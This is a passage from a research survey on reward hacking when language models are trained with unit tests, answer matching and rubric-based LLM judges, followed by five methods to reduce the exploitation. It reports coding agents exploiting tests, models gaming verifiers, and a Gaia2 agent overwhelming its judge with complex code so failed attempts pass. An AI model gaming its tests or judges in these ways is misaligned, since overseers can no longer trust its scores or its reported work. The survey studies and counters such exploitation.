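To test what happens when a policy trains on such tasks, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems, five times with each of two rewards. One reward was for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other was for passing about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang published the main hypotheses in advance.

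The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that the larger test set rejected, and an audit confirmed that about 48% of these were wrong. Rewarding wrong programs hardly affected accuracy on new problems, as Gupta and Joshi's survey also reports. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was the same in the first training steps as later. The largest group of them contained 55 different wrong programs with no sign of a shared trick, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the original tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making, and that the model did not learn from them to exploit the tests.

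That is a milder result than the rising exploitation under GPT-4o-mini, possibly because a model can exploit a gap in one problem's tests only on that problem, but can exploit a judge's tendency to accept implied content on thousands of questions. Zhang's runs were also short and used small models, and the paper limits its conclusions to them.

Stronger models do exploit tests on purpose-built tasks. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which coding agents given impossible tasks often exploited the tests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* cites a study by Helff and colleagues in which language models gamed the verifier on inductive reasoning tasks, which require finding a general rule from examples. The researchers exposed the shortcuts by changing the form of a problem without changing its logic.

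Answer matching has a different weakness in that it gives the same reward to a sound derivation, a lucky guess and a fabricated argument that ends in the right number (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). A policy trained this way can become more accurate while its written reasoning becomes less trustworthy.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests this with decisions made by explicit rules. Because the rules are written as code, a program can compute exactly whether a model has given the right decision and the right reasons for it. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter policies and compared the exactly computed reward with seven degraded versions. A reward for the decision alone reached its maximum within a few steps, after which the policy learned nothing more from it. Damage increased 2.3 times as fast with verifier error when the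 verifier was too generous as when it was too strict.

Pass/fail rewards therefore protect against some exploits better than others. Checking answers with an exact program avoids a judge's misreadings, and requiring every test to pass means that trivial partial successes, such as the programs that printed "0" in *Agnostics*, earn no reward. But a pass/fail reward can't enforce a requirement that the tests or answer key don't cover, and if a language model assigns the reward, that model's errors remain.

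### Do more criteria leave fewer loopholes?

Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in general for measuring several qualities of a response at once. Human goals have many dimensions, and a reward compresses them into one number, so very different responses earn the same reward. Optimisation then favours whichever is easiest to produce. On this view, a rubric that checks accuracy, relevance and safety separately can distinguish responses that a single overall score would treat as equal.

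*Gaia2* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that act through software tools. When its developers used the benchmark's verifier as a reward, an agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its actions. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the result, so it accepted failed attempts. Adding a general check on the style of the agent's output stopped the exploit.

Whether extra criteria make a rubric harder to exploit also depends on how their scores are combined. Suppose a response meets five of ten criteria, and a trick such as confident wording has an independent 30% chance of fooling the judge on each unmet criterion. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the trick must work on all five, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening. Under a normalized sum, each unmet criterion is another chance to gain credit, so the trick raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.65, and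 GRPO can turn a difference of that size into a strong update. If the trick influences the judge's impression of the whole response, the errors are no longer independent and the all-or-nothing reward gives less protection.

The evidence from medicine doesn't favour long summed rubrics. The rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analysed averaged about 26 criteria per question, and the trained policy still gave answers that the panel disliked when it judged them without the rubrics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a single rating based on the whole rubric preserved appropriateness better than separate points for each criterion. The check that worked in *Gaia2* targeted unwanted output that the developers had already seen. Another twenty criteria listing facts to mention would not have blocked that output, and they would not penalise advice to put butter on a burn.

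## What reduces the exploitation?

Five methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to reduce exploitation without a stronger judge. One targets judge errors, and the other four mainly target omissions from the rubric. All five reportedly produce better policies than ordinary rubric training. However, quality still eventually fell in the two studies that tracked it over long runs.

### Hiding criteria at random

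A trick that satisfies a generic criterion such as "well organized" earns the same reward at every step. *Rubric Dropout* makes that reward less dependable by ignoring a random share of a prompt's criteria when computing the reward, with a new selection each time the prompt comes up. It always keeps at least three criteria and uses the same reduced rubric for all rollouts in a group, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra judging.

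The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on *RubricHub*'s medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regraded answers to questions from two outside benchmarks with their own criteria. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%.

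The table shows percentages for the largest policy. Claude assigned all the scores, and "wrongly credited" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

| Benchmark | Criteria hidden | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 400–600 | Wrongly credited, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
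| HealthBench-Hard | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| ResearchQA | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| ResearchQA | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout reduces wrong credit but leaves most of it in place, and it can't enforce a requirement that is missing from the criteria. With half the criteria hidden, the science policy had still lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than hiding none.

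The medical gains may be partly luck, since nearly every configuration had only one training run. The exception, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria hidden, scored 26.2 in its first run and 23.1 in its second, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 7-point science gain is well above the 3.1-point gap between those two runs.

The paper's explanation concerns noise. Let δ*ₖ* be the gap between a response's verdict on criterion *k* and its group's average verdict, *wₖ* the criterion's weight, and *f* the share of criteria hidden. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the response's lead *u* over its group has

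$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose all weights are 1 and two responses each lead by 0.8, one through a single criterion and the other through 0.2 on each of four. With half the criteria hidden, both leads average 0.4, but the standard deviation is 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second. A trick that depends on one criterion therefore gets a noisier reward than a broadly better answer. The researchers offer this only as intuition. The argument is weaker for a template that works on thousands of prompts, because each prompt gets its own random selection of criteria and much of the noise averages out.

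Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and hides each group as a unit. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain comes from the second pair of runs with the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. In the first pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

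### Would stopping early do as well?

The best checkpoints in the table are nearly as good without dropout as with it. On ResearchQA, the policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, about 10 points above what the dropout policies averaged late in training. Taking the best of 30 evaluations inflates that peak slightly, but stopping training at the right time would clearly have raised the score more than dropout did.

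Knowing when to stop training is difficult because the training judge's score keeps rising. A developer needs an outside measure, such as a stronger judge's scores on separate questions, which is practical to run every 20 steps but not on every rollout. The self-internalization gap takes less compute but can't detect omissions. Dropout makes the timing less critical because a policy that trains for too long degrades less.

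### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for omissions in rubrics before a policy can exploit them. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model writes from the question alone. The same model then writes an answer intended to meet every criterion but fail the task, and names the flaw. The training judge grades this answer. If the answer passes in full, the model decides, without seeing the rubric, whether the flaw is real and serious. A repair step then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a final review finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle ends after seven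 rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

Because an attack must succeed against the actual training judge, the repairs can fix both omissions and wording that this judge misinterprets.

Yang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The original rubrics favored the better answer 70.1% of the time, and the repaired ones did so 77.1% of the time. Rubrics repaired with an attacker that only described possible flaws, instead of writing a flawed answer, reached 71.7%. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer than the originals, averaging 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 on one benchmark.

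They then trained three Qwen policies on 2,000 real chatbot queries. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with the original rubrics and 33.6% after training with the repaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, the repair added only 0.7 points, from 41.7% to 42.4%.

Yang and colleagues describe their evidence about reward hacking as "indirect". They compare finished policies and don't show whether the judge's score and an outside score diverged during training. The same model also serves as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so a flaw it doesn't recognize can remain after every round.

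### Telling very good answers apart

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask where a reward's errors do the most harm. If training includes a KL penalty of strength β and π₀ is the starting model, the ideal trained policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the rewards of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of responses by reward makes up 63% of the trained policy's output, and the lower half makes up less than 1%. Confusing an excellent answer with a good one therefore does much more harm than confusing a bad answer with a terrible one.

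One method collects answers from models stronger than the policy and scores them with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and writes criteria that separate them, and the process repeats with the new rubric. In one medical example, two answers tied until a new criterion required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. This addresses omissions in the rubric, particularly those that matter only once answers are already good.

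With Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy, refining the initial rubrics on four pairs of strong, varied answers raised the score from 30.0% to 35.1% on HealthBench and from 26.9% to 30.2% on PRBench, a finance benchmark. Refining them on one pair of answers from a weaker model didn't improve either score. The paper also reports larger gains in win rate, but GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged those comparisons, a setup chosen to isolate the effect of refinement.

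In longer runs, refinement delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The refined rubrics still matched GPT-4.1's preference on only 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3%, counting ties as errors. Many of the changes also required more content. In the health rubrics, 16.7% of refinements required an explicit statement or justification, while 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions. That could worsen the imbalance towards presence criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics.

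The same formula shows that a stronger KL penalty reduces exploitation but also limits improvement. At β = 1, the top tenth makes up only 15% of the output, so errors there matter less. But even a perfect reward would produce a policy that beats the starting model only 58% of the time, compared with 90% at β = 0.1. The penalty reduces the effect of both judge errors and omissions by restricting what the policy learns from the reward, good or bad. The medical experiment with summed criteria showed the same trade-off.

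### Asking a narrower question

Some questions are too open for any rubric to cover well. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to do "machine learning trading". So many answers would be acceptable that a rubric either picks out arbitrary facts or stays vague. When a model wrote rubrics for such questions, 67% of the criteria required specific facts. During training on these rubrics, the policy's answers grew by 56%, from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters, and its hedging language more than doubled.

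QUBRIC rewrites the question before writing the rubric. Four strong models answer the original question, and the system extracts the key points from their answers. It then builds a realistic scenario whose answer is one or two of those points. For example, a question about trading becomes a case in which a trader's model is 95% accurate on past data but loses money in live trading. The answer is that information from the future leaked into the training data. Next, a model compares a strong answer with the policy's own and writes criteria for what the policy's answer lacks. Training uses only the questions on which the policy already earns between 20% and 50% of the credit.

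The key points help keep rewritten questions useful for training. In one example, rewriting without them turned a question about safe testosterone levels into a request for the exact figure in a named 2018 guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO had no difference in reward to learn from. With the key points, 10 of the 13 criteria distinguished between the answers.

On rewritten questions, the share of criteria requiring specific facts fell to 38%, and the share requiring a chain of reasoning rose from 6% to 25%. The paper calls the resulting answers concise because they grew only from about 3,000 to 5,000 characters, but that is proportionally at least as much growth as before. The answers are shorter mostly because the rewritten questions often call for two or three sentences. Rewriting mainly addresses omissions, but it may also reduce judge errors, since different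 judges agreed more often on criteria that contained the facts needed for grading.

The policy, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 71.0 on the hard prompts of ArenaHard before reinforcement learning, 68.6 after training on the original questions and 76.5 after training on the rewritten ones. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories that has exact answers, the three scores were 64.5, 64.7 and 68.8. Without the filter for difficulty, the ArenaHard score was only 69.7, so choosing suitable questions mattered as well as rewriting them. The method replaces open questions with narrower ones, so it doesn't solve the problem of grading open questions.

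### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria for problems that appear only during training. At each step, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a comparison policy, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. A separate model, o3-mini, examines each pair and writes criteria for useful differences that the rubric doesn't cover. The system then removes duplicates and adds the remaining criteria, about eight, to the human-written ones.

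The method targets omissions, and a short proof explains why filling them should help. If *g* is the update that a complete rubric would produce and *ĝ* the one from the actual rubric, then

$$\lVert g - \hat g \rVert \le S \sum_{k \in \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

where *S* measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Each missing criterion that the method recovers lowers the limit on the error. The proof assumes that the recovered criteria belong in the complete rubric, so it offers no protection against o3-mini adding a bad one.

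The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column comes from separate runs on science questions written by experts. All figures are percentages.

| Training reward | Held-out human rubrics | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| Plus fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 36.6 |
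| Plus new criteria, compared with starting model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| Plus new criteria, compared with previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

Between the first and last rows, the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate rises by 25 points but the length-adjusted rate by only 2.2, so most of the apparent improvement is associated with longer answers. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond over using only human rubrics is about four of the 198 questions.

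### Criteria that drift with the policy

When criteria come from the policy's own answers, the standard can shift with the policy. Suppose the policy gradually starts recommending butter for burns. Comparing its answers with those of the starting model, which never gave that advice, reveals the change, and o3-mini can write a criterion against it. Comparing them with answers from the previous step may reveal nothing, because the earlier policy gives almost the same advice.

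The preferences of the model that writes the criteria can also accumulate in the rubric. If o3-mini favors detailed answers, it may add criteria that reward detail. The policy then writes more detailed answers, and the next round of criteria is based on those answers. The changing rubric also makes the training reward harder to interpret, since a score of 0.7 at step 500 isn't equivalent to 0.7 at step 100.

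Rezaei and colleagues limit drift by keeping all the human-written criteria throughout training, and *DR Tulu* never drops its initial ones. Comparing results from Rezaei and colleagues' two comparison policies gives a rough check for drift. Using the previous step gave slightly better scores on the held-out rubrics, while using the starting model gave a better length-adjusted win rate. On the science questions, using the starting model also won 61.0% of comparisons judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 56.5% for the previous step. Drift would produce differences like these, but they are small and could be due to chance. Rezaei and colleagues analyze the themes of the new criteria but don't test whether the standard had shifted for the worse.

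Writing every criterion before training rules out this kind of drift, but the rubric then can't be changed to address an exploit that nobody anticipated. Yang and colleagues point out that criteria added during training, by contrast, address only faults the policy has already shown.

### Penalties, length limits and verified answers

Penalties for particular faults work best when developers have already seen the fault and the judge can recognize it. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' test of a shopping assistant, rubrics written for each question raised average helpfulness from 54.8 to 69.7, but the rate of invented product identifiers rose from 11.3% to 29.5%, and the rate of repeated recommendations rose from 2.8% to 13.2%. Adding five general criteria aimed at such faults cut these rates to 7.7% and 1.6%, while helpfulness stayed at 68.8. *AdvancedIF* takes the same approach with the two criteria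 it adds to every rubric. In *RubricHub*, penalties didn't help because the judge applied them too inaccurately.

The general criteria in the table above penalize no particular fault. They lowered the score on held-out rubrics by 1.6 points but raised the length-adjusted win rate by 2.3, so a developer who looked only at rubric scores would have discarded them.

Length limits curb overlong answers, the most visible form of exploitation, but they don't make the reward more accurate. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also trained a policy with a learned preference model, and its answers became so long that its ArenaHard score fell from 71.0 to 25.8. With a length penalty it scored 71.4, barely higher than before training. In the medical experiment with summed criteria, shorter answers were also hardly more appropriate.

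Where a question has a checkable answer, a designer can mix a verified binary term into the reward. None of the five studies tests this, but arithmetic shows what it could do. Let *v* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *q* the rubric score, and λ the weight of the binary term:

$$r = \lambda v + (1-\lambda)q$$

With λ = 0.3, a wrong answer with a perfect rubric score gets a reward of 0.70, while a correct answer that meets half the rubric gets 0.65. Correct answers are guaranteed to score higher than wrong ones only if λ is above 0.5. When every rollout in a group is wrong, the binary term is the same for all of them, so GRPO ranks them by the rubric alone and the policy can still exploit the rubric's loopholes. The same happens when every rollout is correct, so the binary term can't discourage padding in those groups.

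### Results outside the training rubric

All five methods improved on ordinary rubric training by at least one measure that used neither the training rubric nor the training judge. The table gives the most independent of these measures from each study, starting with tests that have exact answers. The two HealthBench-Hard rows use different scoring rules, so their scores aren't comparable.

| Study | Mainly addresses | Independent measure | Ordinary rubrics | With the remedy |
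|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | Omissions | MuSR, exact answers | 64.7 | 68.8 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Omissions | GPQA-Diamond, exact answers | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| *Rubric Dropout* | Judge errors | HealthBench-Hard, judge from another company | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Omissions | HealthBench | 30.0 | 35.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Omissions | HealthBench-Hard, larger judge from the same family | 29.6 | 32.2 |

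Checking against exact answers avoids the problem of a lenient judge, but it can't detect whether a correct answer is padded or badly organized. Most HealthBench criteria still reward answers for including content. A direct test for omissions is to have people, or strong judges without a rubric, compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. None of the five studies used human raters for this. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard come close because they compare whole answers. In length-adjusted AlpacaEval results, RubricArmor beat unrepaired rubrics by 0.7 to 6.2 points depending on the policy, and the criteria that Rezaei and colleagues added during training beat human rubrics alone by 2.4 to 3.5 points. *Rubric Dropout* reports no such comparison.

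Only *Rubric Dropout* and *Chasing the Tail* tracked outside scores through long runs. The other three might show the same late decline if training continued. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairing a rubric beforehand would complement dropout during training, but they didn't test the two together.
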